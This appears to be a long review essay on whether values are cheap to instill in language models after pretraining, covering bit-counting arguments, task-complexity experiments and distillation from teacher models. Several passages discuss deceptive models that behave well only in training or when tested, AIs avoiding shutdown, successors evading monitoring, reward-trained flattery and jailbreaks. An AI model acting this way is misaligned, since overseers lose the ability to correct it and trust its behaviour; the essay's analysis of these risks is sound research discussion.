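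In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett replies that GPT-4 is already "pretty good" at this. It usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and follows a user's intent rather than their literal words. He concludes that GPT-4 is probably on a path to a solution about as good as ordinary human judgment, which he considers adequate. MIRI researchers have replied that a safe outcome requires a higher standard.

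Barnett distinguishes between an AI that merely understands values, which might lie about them or stay silent, and a function that people can use to judge outcomes. He thinks GPT-4 provides such a function, because it can generally tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it judges. So his evidence mostly concerns whether GPT-4 knows a value, though GPT-4 also has to be honest enough to report what it knows.

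Barnett argues that a usable judge of outcomes now exists. His argument does not depend on how much data or effort that judge took to make, and OpenAI has not published how much post-training GPT-4 received. But the small-data experiments can extend his argument. If a thousand examples or a long prompt are enough to make a base model answer questions, they are also enough to let people consult much of its knowledge of values.

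Even some pessimists accept that models will have this knowledge. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that the main difficulty is not that AIs misunderstand what their supervisors want. For those pessimists, the open question is how much more training an AI needs before it acts on what it knows.

### A difference of a few bits

A small amount of data could be enough if the examples only have to pick out a character the model can already produce. Suppose a base model can produce any of a million characters, all equally likely, and each training example rules out half of those that remain. Twenty examples would then leave about one, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Teaching the model a new character would take much more data, since the examples would have to convey the whole character.

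A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, applies this reasoning to deceptive models, the case that worries pessimists most. A deceptive model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, which it will pursue when it gets the chance, while an aligned model behaves well because it has the intended values. The contributor estimates that descriptions of the two differ in length by at most 1 to 1,000 lines of code, or 1 to 1,000 bits, and concludes that very little data is needed to get the aligned one. Of all the arguments that values are easy to instill, this one depends most directly on sample efficiency.

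The reasoning assumes that training favors simpler solutions. If each bit saved doubles a solution's initial probability, and the aligned solution is k bits longer than the deceptive one, then after n examples

odds of deceptive to aligned = 2^(k − nb),

where b is the average number of bits of evidence that an example gives for the aligned solution. With k = 1,000 and b = 1, the odds are even after 1,000 examples. After 1,020 they are about a million to one in favor of the aligned model. Lines of code would make k much larger than bits would, because a thousand lines of 40 characters come to about 320,000 bits before compression. But even 320,000 examples are few compared with a pretraining corpus.

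The value of b matters more than the value of k. If a deceptive model would give the same answers as an aligned one, b is zero and no number of such examples can distinguish the two. The contributor proposes training a model before it knows how to deceive, using synthetic examples of AIs that behave well even when the people around them behave badly, and others designed to expose a misaligned model. That would keep b above zero as long as the developers got the timing right, but counting bits can't guarantee that they will.

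The estimate of k is a guess, supported mainly by reasoning about the human brain. Proponents reason that people's innate drives are simple, that most adult values come from learning, and that many other simple reward functions would therefore work about as well. Pope and Belrose also stress how simple these drives are. Byrnes asks what use a simple solution is when nobody knows what it is. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala suggests that researchers who can experiment on an AI and look inside it should find simple drives easier to reproduce than complex ones.

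### Counting successes as well as failures

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist. Many people took this as evidence that alignment is hard. If it was, the many assistants that haven't behaved this way are evidence that alignment is easier than they feared.

This follows from the rules of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that alignment is hard and F a bad failure in the next chatbot. Then

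P(H) = P(H | F) × P(F) + P(H | no F) × P(no F).

The present probability of H is an average of what it would be after a failure and after a success, so if a failure would raise it, a success must lower it. Suppose someone thinks H is 50% likely, and puts the chance of a bad failure at 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false. A failure should raise their estimate to 75%, and a success should lower it to 33%.

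A failure and a success don't have to change an estimate by the same amount. Someone might expect a chatbot to behave well 95% of the time if alignment is hard and 99% of the time if it is easy. If they start out 50% confident that alignment is hard, a failure would raise that to 83%, while a success would lower it only to 49%. These numbers fit a pessimist who always expected weak AIs to behave well in chat and fears only what stronger ones will do. That position is consistent, but a pessimist who adopted it only after the assistants turned out well is avoiding the evidence. Small changes also add up over many successes, but developers train chatbots with similar methods, so each success adds less evidence than an independent one would.

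### More capable systems

Optimists disagree about how far the evidence from present models applies to future ones. *Success without dignity* says that the alignment problem for roughly human-level AI may be "easy, trivial or nonexistent", or may be "fiendishly hard". If it is easy, developers could cheaply make enough aligned AIs to greatly outnumber the misaligned ones.

Pope and Belrose extend their claim to superhuman AI, arguing that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next, and that this could continue up to very high levels of capability. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that this works if each generation can make sure its successor is aligned in a strong sense. He thinks it doesn't clearly work if people can only use monitoring and other safeguards to keep the successor from causing a catastrophe, because the successor may be waiting for a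 task that no human can oversee.

Belrose also thinks their arguments apply beyond language models, to almost any AI whose developers align it by directly optimizing its internal workings, as gradient-based training does. That may be true of the arguments about control, but Millidge and Barnett rely on models that have learned from human writing. Developers could still directly optimize a system that learned mainly by trial and error, but it would have absorbed far fewer human judgments for a small dataset to bring out.

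## The view that only outward behavior is cheap

Many people who doubt that a small amount of fine-tuning data can instill values accept the experiments and agree that models know a great deal about what people value. But they deny that either is evidence of how a model will act once good behavior is no longer to its advantage.

### Knowing without caring

This point is older than chatbots. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a technical agenda in which MIRI warned that a system smart enough to work out its designers' intentions might still not pursue them, just as people who understand natural selection still use contraception. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same point with a genie that knows what its master means but doesn't care. On Barnett's narrow reading, the genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote down and ignores only what they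 meant by it. Nobody writes down a goal for a language model in this way, but the worry still applies. If training leaves a model with slightly wrong motives, learning that its developers intended different ones gives it no reason to change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in a comment on Barnett's post that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He treats predicting and preferring as separate problems, and says progress on the first helps with the second about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

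Soares makes this objection to Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He says it was "never under dispute" that an AI will figure out what people want, and the hard part is getting it to care. He imagines developers who train an AI on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons as he did. The AI might then conclude, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it isn't human, that strangers are trying to use it, and that it should find out what it wants before helping them. In that case, the developers would have copied his way of thinking but not his motives.

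Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument. He and Belrose claim that values are easy both to know and to connect to decisions, so a model would adopt them before it became capable of great harm. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more cautious. It accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but finds it significant that models learn such concepts very early, from human text. This makes it more likely that the concepts shape the models' motives, though no one knows by how much.

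Commenters on Barnett's post also argued about whether a short instruction could connect values to decisions. According to one summary, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, a program now needs only a few bits to specify human values, because it can ask GPT what is good. Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, while a language model built into the AI would share the AI's knowledge. That would improve the advice, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the system would follow the advice.

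Pessimists can't show that present models don't care, either. One commenter asks what anyone knows about the inside of a language model that would justify saying it only predicts what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that a chatbot jailbroken into giving out a nerve gas recipe had been playing a harmless character and has switched to another. But they also doubt that it made sense, in mid-2025, to speak of such a model's preferences. They suspect there is something more like a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms", which nobody knows how to interpret.

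Another of Barnett's commenters grants that current models care about people's preferences, but says a powerful AI should also care about nothing that competes with those preferences, keep caring in new situations, and still care when it is applied with much greater force. He would change his mind if developers made models that resist jailbreaks without input or output filters. This version of the objection is more useful because researchers can test it without settling what caring is.

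### Why skills might carry over when values don't

Soares expects the gap to widen as AI improves, because he thinks capabilities generalize further than alignment. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as they answer others. The company decides alignment was easy. Then one system starts to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, which he calls a "sharp left turn". But it also begins to avoid being shut down and to deceive people when that helps.

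He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because they are useful almost everywhere. He compares these lessons to a well that a system can slide into from many directions. Training doesn't fix the system's goals in the same way, and nothing as strong pulls them toward what people want. Skill at planning also works against some trained habits, such as accepting shutdown, because a system can't achieve most goals once somebody switches it off.

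Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would count for little, since he expects AIs to keep improving on such tests until the turn comes. His position is consistent, but he admits that few observations could prove him wrong in time. He also relies on a comparison with human evolution, which Pope rejects, arguing that evolution and machine learning work too differently to predict one from the other. The argument about being switched off doesn't depend on this comparison, but it assumes a system that pursues goals over long periods.

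A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, gave a more detailed account in a 2026 post of why alignment does not generalize well. The researcher doesn't think a shortage of data is the cause, because a method that learned far more from each example would, by default, improve skills without fixing the problem with values.

The post's main reason is that training is never quite what developers think they have set up. If they mean to teach a model weather records and load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it still learns something useful. Mistakes in training for values are more harmful. If raters reward agreeable answers over sincere ones, the model becomes agreeable. An AI with something like human empathy might score worse than one without it, because it would spend time wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems was the right thing to do.

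Models also tend to correct their own errors in skill. Suppose training leaves a model with the false rule that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always begins with 2. When it tries to simulate a suspension bridge, its results will be inconsistent, and it can find the mistake. Now suppose that training for niceness leaves it with a desire to make people dependent on it. That desire won't make its calculations come out wrong. The model may still notice the desire, but whether it gets rid of it depends on its other desires. An AI that wanted above all to have the values its trainers intended would correct itself, but developers would first have to instill that desire reliably.

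Millidge's point that judging is easier than achieving doesn't answer this argument, since a flattering model may judge accurately that it is flattering someone. A better reply is that values do get feedback from the world, because users complain and developers retrain models. The contrast with bridges is therefore strongest for a system that nobody supervises anymore.

The part about faulty rewards has some support from present systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* traces much of current models' bad behavior to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, which trains models to look successful. The researchers, who work with these models, judge that training meant to improve the models' character has not overcome this in practice, and they are unsure how much of the problem better grading would remove.

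### What an example can rule out

The claim that the amount of data isn't the problem can be put into numbers. Take two goals that a model might have after training. The intended one is to tell children the truth about the moon landing, and the other is to say whatever raters like to hear. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,024 against the intended goal. Each training example multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

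P(example | intended goal) / P(example | other goal).

If a child asks how the astronauts got home, both goals lead to the same true answer, so the ratio is 1. After a thousand such examples the odds are still 1 to 1,024.

Suppose a child asks whether the astronauts could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. They couldn't, but many raters believe they could. Suppose also that a model with the intended goal answers "no" two-thirds of the time, and a model with the other goal one-third of the time. A training answer of "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is one bit of evidence for the intended goal. Ten such examples make the odds even, and twenty make them 1,024 to 1 in favor of the intended goal.

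So the coverage of the examples matters rather than their number, for the same reason as in the estimate for deceptive models. A dataset of 1,010 examples with ten of the useful kind provides about a hundredth of a bit per example on average, and all the information comes from those ten.

Mistaken labels count against the intended goal. If a rater approves the myth about the Great Wall, the ratio is one half, and

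odds for the intended goal = 2^(r − w − 10),

where r is the number of distinguishing examples with the right answer and w the number with the wrong one. With 45 right and 55 wrong, the odds fall to about one in a million, and collecting more examples from the same raters would push them lower. This is the Goodfire researcher's argument about faulty rewards in miniature.

Knowing more about values doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to adopt them. A commenter on Barnett's post argues that as a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of what it knows, including the goals nobody wants. Suppose the intended goal once took 500 bits to describe and an unwanted one took 490, and a better model needs only 40 and 30. If each extra bit halves a goal's initial probability, the intended goal starts out 1,024 times less likely than the unwanted one in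 both cases. The gap might also shrink, which would favor the optimists, but a drop from 500 bits to 40 isn't evidence that it has.

This problem is familiar in machine learning, even though real networks don't come with two labeled goals. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. They conclude that standard testing can't provide assurance that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe.

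People who think values are easy to instill can accept this arithmetic and reply that developers choose the examples. In the calculation, twenty well-chosen examples were enough, which is fewer than LIMA used. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding decisions that ordinary chat data leave out, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and how to think about one's own goals. Developers could also put the same decisions in more varied contexts. Learning from few examples would help too, because developers could check each one more carefully.

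However, developers have to know which goals they are trying to rule out. The Great Wall example works because somebody noticed that raters believe a myth. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, an example works only if the model believes the situation is real. The proposal to broaden training has a related weakness, as noted in the proposal itself. The added scenarios could backfire if they amount to lying to a highly intelligent system.

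### Systems that learn after release

Byrnes has a different objection to Pope and Belrose. If the most powerful AIs are trained much as language models are now, many of the pair's optimistic claims seem plausible to him, though so do many pessimistic ones. But he expects those AIs to learn more like brains do, and thinks the essay wouldn't apply to them. A pretrained language model reproduces human behavior because it is trained to predict human text. People imitate one another only when they want to, and an AI that learned by trial and error would likewise need a motive to copy human kindness.

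He also disputes the lesson that Pope and Belrose draw from children. He argues that children become kind mainly because evolution gave them the drives for it, and that parents deserve almost no credit. He adds that RLHF doesn't recreate those drives. It approximates what adults prefer, which is only loosely related to the drives, much as an adult's sense of humor is only loosely related to what makes a baby laugh.

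The AI Byrnes has in mind would also keep learning after release. He compares it to a startup founder, who has to keep mastering unfamiliar subjects. Tests done before release would become less informative about such a system over time, and a thousand examples of good behavior would be a shrinking share of what it had learned from. Belrose replies that developers can let the AI keep learning during the tests and see what happens. That would catch changes that appear within the test period, but Byrnes is thinking of changes over years, in more kinds of work than anyone could simulate.

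Even an easy technical solution wouldn't reassure him, because some developers might not use it. That is a reason to expect a bad outcome, but it doesn't affect how much data it takes to instill values.

### Values from the first token

If a small dataset added late changes only outward behavior, developers could try adding values earlier. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call the present method "putting lipstick on a pig". Their view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They think that values added after pretraining are only superficial, and that this is why jailbreaks remove them so easily. They conclude that developers should rewrite the pretraining text, whereas Millidge concludes that pretraining has already taught the values.

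Aydin and colleagues would turn the corpus into the experience of a single narrator. The text of *Moby Dick* would begin with the narrator saying that today it is reading *Moby Dick*. A biography of a scientist who falsified data would come with reflections on how one lie required more lies. Other passages would be conversations, such as one in which a grandfather explains why it is worth being kind. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty through historical cases of corruption to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Because the model would learn every fact through the same narrator, the researchers hope that its skills would become difficult to separate from its values.

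Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest using existing assistants. They argue that an assistant that users can jailbreak would still be safe for this job, because nobody would be trying to jailbreak it. The new model would then take its values from a teacher model whose own values were added late, and any flaws in those values would enter the corpus from the beginning. Developers would also lose a neutral base model that they could adapt to many products, although Aydin and colleagues question whether such a model was ever neutral.

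The proposal is untested at scale. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment of their own, though they find earlier work on using human feedback during pretraining encouraging. They accept that their method may well not be enough by itself. Like a small dataset, a trillion tokens in which the narrator always behaves well would be equally consistent with a model that shares the narrator's values and one that has only learned to predict what the narrator does next.

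## The view that almost everything is cheap after pretraining

On the third view, values may well need little data to instill after pretraining, but almost everything else does too. A thousand examples made LLaMA a good assistant, but that is evidence about values in particular only if other things need much more data. If a base model can also become good at arithmetic or translation with very few examples, then successful fine-tuning on a small dataset mainly shows how much the model had already learned.

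Vergara-Browne and colleagues state this view best, although they never discuss values. They wanted to make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise, because Zhou and colleagues had not defined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and other researchers had tested the hypothesis in ways that were hard to compare. Some counted training examples, some counted the weights they had to change, and others changed no weights and wrote a prompt. Critics interpreted the hypothesis in yet another way. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that scores keep rising as a power law when developers add fine-tuning examples, which is a problem for anyone who expects a few examples to be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose bits as a common measure.

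### The shortest program for a task

They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. If the task is grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program P then has the score

score(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x drawn from p,

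which in this case is its accuracy. The complexity of the task at performance δ is

C(T_δ) = the smallest length of P, in bits, such that score(P) ≥ δ.

With δ = 90%, this is the length of the shortest program that solves nine problems in ten. The program must contain everything it uses, including a way to interpret English, so it would presumably be very long.

Now let the program use a pretrained model's weights, written θ, without counting them toward its length. The conditional complexity is

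C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ.

This is a precise version of marginal cost. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If a task took a billion bits from scratch and 5,000 with the model, the model would contain all but 5,000 of those billion bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, which means that b bits are enough to bring it to a score of δ. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model is adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a small b and a high δ. They found no principled way to set thresholds for b and δ, so they report the trade-off between them.

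The word "complex" matters because a program that prints "Sorry, I can't help with that" would get full marks on a test made up entirely of harmful requests. That program takes a few hundred bits and uses no model, so a short program for such a test would reveal nothing about what the model had learned. The definitions also separate two arguments that values take little information to instill. Pope and Belrose argue that values are simple, which is a claim that C(T_δ) is small. Millidge argues mainly that models learn values from their training text, which would make C(T_δ | θ) small even if values were complicated.

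Two inequalities connect the marginal and total figures:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant,

where K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. Access to a model can't make a task harder, because a program can ignore the model. And anyone without the model could write a program that first produces the weights and then uses them. The argument for cheap values counts K(θ) for capabilities but not for values, although it is the same for both.

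### Data, weights and prompts as programs

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so nobody can compute these quantities exactly. But any program that reaches a score gives an upper bound on the complexity at that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote such programs in Python. They counted the script and any data or weights it loads, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

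The data programs contain training examples compressed using the language model's own predictions, so a token to which the model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Without any predictions, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 17 bits, according to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). The program decompresses a batch of examples and trains the model on it before moving to the next batch, then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model.

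Other programs contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Each adapter weight usually takes 16 bits. The remaining programs contain a compressed prompt, which they place before every test question. Measuring programs in bits puts LIMA's thousand examples and Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt on the same scale.

### What a few thousand bits can do

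Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. The tasks were GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems; English-to-French translation; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas.

Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably ordinary code, since the scripts for prompting take about 3,700 bits. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

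Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% in mathematics with 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about 275 times as many as it needed for 72.2%. A few hundred bytes can bring a model to a good score, but its best score can take thousands of times more, so people can accept the same results and still disagree about whether adaptation is superficial. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Retraining only the model's output layer, which Chen and colleagues (2025) had used to define superficial knowledge, gave neither short programs nor high scores.

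Olmo3-7B reached its best mathematics score with about 5 million bits (roughly 0.6 megabytes) and its best IFEval score with about 25 million (roughly 3 megabytes). SmolLM3's mathematics score kept rising until 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes). That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program amounts to a complete replacement for the model. A far shorter program probably exists, because the whole mathematics dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program containing the data could in principle repeat the fine-tuning and arrive at the same weights.

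Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. Post-training had a larger effect on the program length needed. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made hardly any difference to the scores. The researchers point out that this may be partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

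Post-training SmolLM3 also took 37.5 billion tokens, about 150 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token, after 32 terabytes in the main stage of pretraining. Adding a behavior to the finished assistant takes a kilobyte only because its developers have already completed both stages. Developers who say that a value took very little data therefore need to say which model they started with.

### LIMA in kilobytes

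Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA on about 750,000 tokens. They didn't compress them, so the number of bits per token has to be assumed. At 2 bits each,

750,000 × 2 = 1.5 million bits ≈ 190 kilobytes.

LLaMA's 65 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 130 gigabytes, nearly 700,000 times as much as the dataset. Even at 17 bits per token, the dataset would be only 1.6 megabytes, and the weights would still be about 80,000 times larger.

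Two parts of the earlier experiments dealt more directly with values, and they would take even fewer bits. At 2 bits per token, LIMA's 13 examples of rejecting a harmful request would take a little over a kilobyte, if they were as long as the other examples the team wrote. URIAL's 1,011-token prompt, which made Llama-2-7B much safer, would take about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, at the same rate.

A small dataset can be enough for mathematics as well as for manners, so these numbers alone don't show that values are unusually easy to instill. The program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% in mathematics was 151 kilobytes, slightly less than LIMA's dataset, and 545 bytes were enough for 72.2%. The figures can't establish whether manners or mathematics takes less data, because the models were released years apart and the tests have nothing in common.

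### What pretraining didn't teach

This view has limits, because what a model can learn from a little data after pretraining depends on what the pretraining text contained. If a model had never seen any French, no prompt of a few hundred bytes could teach it to translate into French.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. They go through the training examples in order and record how many bits the correct answer costs before the model trains on it. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

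excess description length = Σ (cost of answer i before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training),

where n is the number of examples. Suppose an answer costs 8 bits while the model can't do the task and 1 bit once it can. If the first example is enough to bring out the ability, the excess is 8 − 1 = 7 bits. If the model needs 500 examples before it improves, the excess is 3,500 bits. If the answers are random, the model has nothing general to learn and the expected excess is zero.

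*Bits That Count* reports that, in real models, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had the relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured elicitation by the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands (10,000 parameters at 16 bits each take up 20 kilobytes).

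These results bring the third view close to Millidge's. Both imply that if a few examples are enough to instill a value, the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. But Millidge expects values to be easier to instill than skills, whereas on the third view little further training should be needed for any behavior that is common in the pretraining text, including cruelty and deceit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge how much releasing a model's weights would help people with a dangerous task.

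### Short programs can be hard to find

A program's length measures how much information it contains, not how much work it took to find. A 16-digit password fits on a scrap of paper, but someone who has lost it may have to try a great many combinations to recover it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, provide an extreme case. They improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the whole network. To find them, the researchers used reinforcement learning on the full training set of 7,500 problems, going through it three times and sampling four solutions per problem each time. That makes

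7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 solutions,

each of which the training program marked right or wrong. A mark carries at most one bit, so the marks supplied up to 90,000 bits of feedback to set numbers that take up 208. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters. The researchers think this is because written solutions contain many details that don't matter for getting the answer right, and supervised training makes the model learn those as well.

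They also suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that fine-tuning mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer. The result is limited because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a post-trained assistant, and its pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models also needed roughly ten times as many parameters to do equally well.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they count only the length of the final program, not the procedure that produced it. How much this leaves out depends on the kind of program. A data program contains its training examples, though not the work of choosing them. An adapter contains none of its training examples, and the researchers trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 examples. For IFEval they had no training answers, so they had a larger Olmo3 model write ten for each of about 15,000 prompts and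 kept the correct ones. The adapter's length doesn't count the larger model or the discarded answers.

Bits also differ in how much human work they take to obtain. Olmo3-7B's main pretraining text came to about 24 terabytes, some 1,700 times the size of the resulting weights, but developers can collect web text automatically. By contrast, people had to write each of LIMA's refusals by hand. An adjustment that makes a model more honest might fit in 26 bytes and still take a million human judgments to find.

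### What a test of values would need

None of these studies tested values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could add such a test if they had a function that scored a response to a given situation. For mathematics, an answer key is enough. Instruction following was harder to score, because earlier researchers had relied on expensive human raters or on language models as judges. They chose IFEval because its rules are easy to check. But a network that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones still scored 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can satisfy some of the rules, such as avoiding commas.

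Consider truthfulness toward a child who asks about the moon landing. A scoring function could compare the answer with known facts. The inputs would also have to include cases like the video channel, where lying pays. If tempting cases make up a share π of the inputs, then

score = (1 − π) × a + π × g,

where a is the average score on ordinary questions and g the average on tempting ones. With a at 95% and one tempting case in 10,000, a model that lies whenever it is tempted scores 94.99%, and a model that never does scores 95.00%. Donoway and colleagues derive the same relation for prediction, where a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average by only πΔ. So a test of values should include temptations far more often than they occur in practice, or report g separately.

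Somebody also has to decide which responses are good. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people agreed about which of two answers was better, giving half credit when only one of them called it a tie, and found agreement of 78% to 82%. Those judgments were about general quality. People would probably agree less about assisted dying or the limits of free speech, and whoever designs the scoring function would then have to pick a side or average over people who disagree.

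Mistakes in the scoring function do more damage here than in an ordinary benchmark, because task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. If raters can't tell honesty from flattery, and flattery takes fewer bits, the measured complexity will be that of flattery. The program that refuses every request reaches the score because of the same weakness, and adding harmless requests to the test would prevent that.

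With an accurate scoring function, task complexity could measure how many bits it takes to make a model show a value, or act on it under the temptations in the test. The measurement would not cover temptations that nobody thought to include.

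## Whether a teacher model paid the cost

A count of training examples leaves out the work that went into any other model that helped produce them. Many small datasets came from an existing assistant, whose developer had already hired people to write and rank answers. If a small dataset works only because such a teacher model wrote it, most of the work behind the student model's good behavior went into training the teacher.

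### How a student learns from a teacher

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) distilled text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained OpenAI model that LIMA later beat, into the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They prompted text-davinci-003 with samples from 175 human-written instructions and answers, and it generated 52,000 similar examples for under $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples with the ordinary supervised loss, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100. In blind comparisons by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

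Developers can also use prompts that people have already typed. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users posted on a sharing site. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers to 80 questions and gave it 92% of ChatGPT's total score, in an evaluation that LMSYS calls "fun and non-scientific".

A teacher model can rate answers as well as write them. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset contains 255,864 answers, while the largest human preference dataset that Cui and colleagues list has 118,263 conversations. They remark that enough preference data "reflects the intrinsic values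 of the annotators", and the annotator here was GPT-4.

GPT-4's scores were a fair substitute for human ones. A reward model trained on them alone predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding human preference data raised this to 71.0%, but that data came largely from the same sources as three of the tests. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the human data made almost no difference (65.2% against 65.1%).

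Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, put both kinds of teaching together. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each UltraFeedback prompt they then took the answer with the highest score and one of the other three at random, and trained on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

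loss = −log σ(β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)]),

where w is the preferred answer, l the other one, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it was after SFT. The loss falls when the model makes w more probable, and l less probable, than they were before.

A typical training run for Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. No one annotated data for Zephyr, but Tunstall and colleagues list both of its teachers as trained with RLHF. The amount of human data used to train those teachers is not public.

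The student can also pick up habits that its developers don't want. When Tunstall and colleagues first trained on the full set of 1.47 million GPT-3.5 dialogues, the model would open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even if the user had only asked how to clean a car. They filtered such answers out. They optimized Zephyr for helpfulness and left safety for later work, so its scores are evidence about how easily a student can acquire a helpful manner, but they provide little evidence about harmlessness.

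### What imitation copied

Alpaca and Vicuna were judged nearly equal to their teachers based on the overall impressions of a few people, or of GPT-4. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined such students more closely. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' and ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

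On standard benchmarks of knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Adding more of ChatGPT's conversations didn't help. One of these benchmarks, Natural Questions, tests recall of facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. The researchers then had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 similar questions and answers as a second dataset.

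| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

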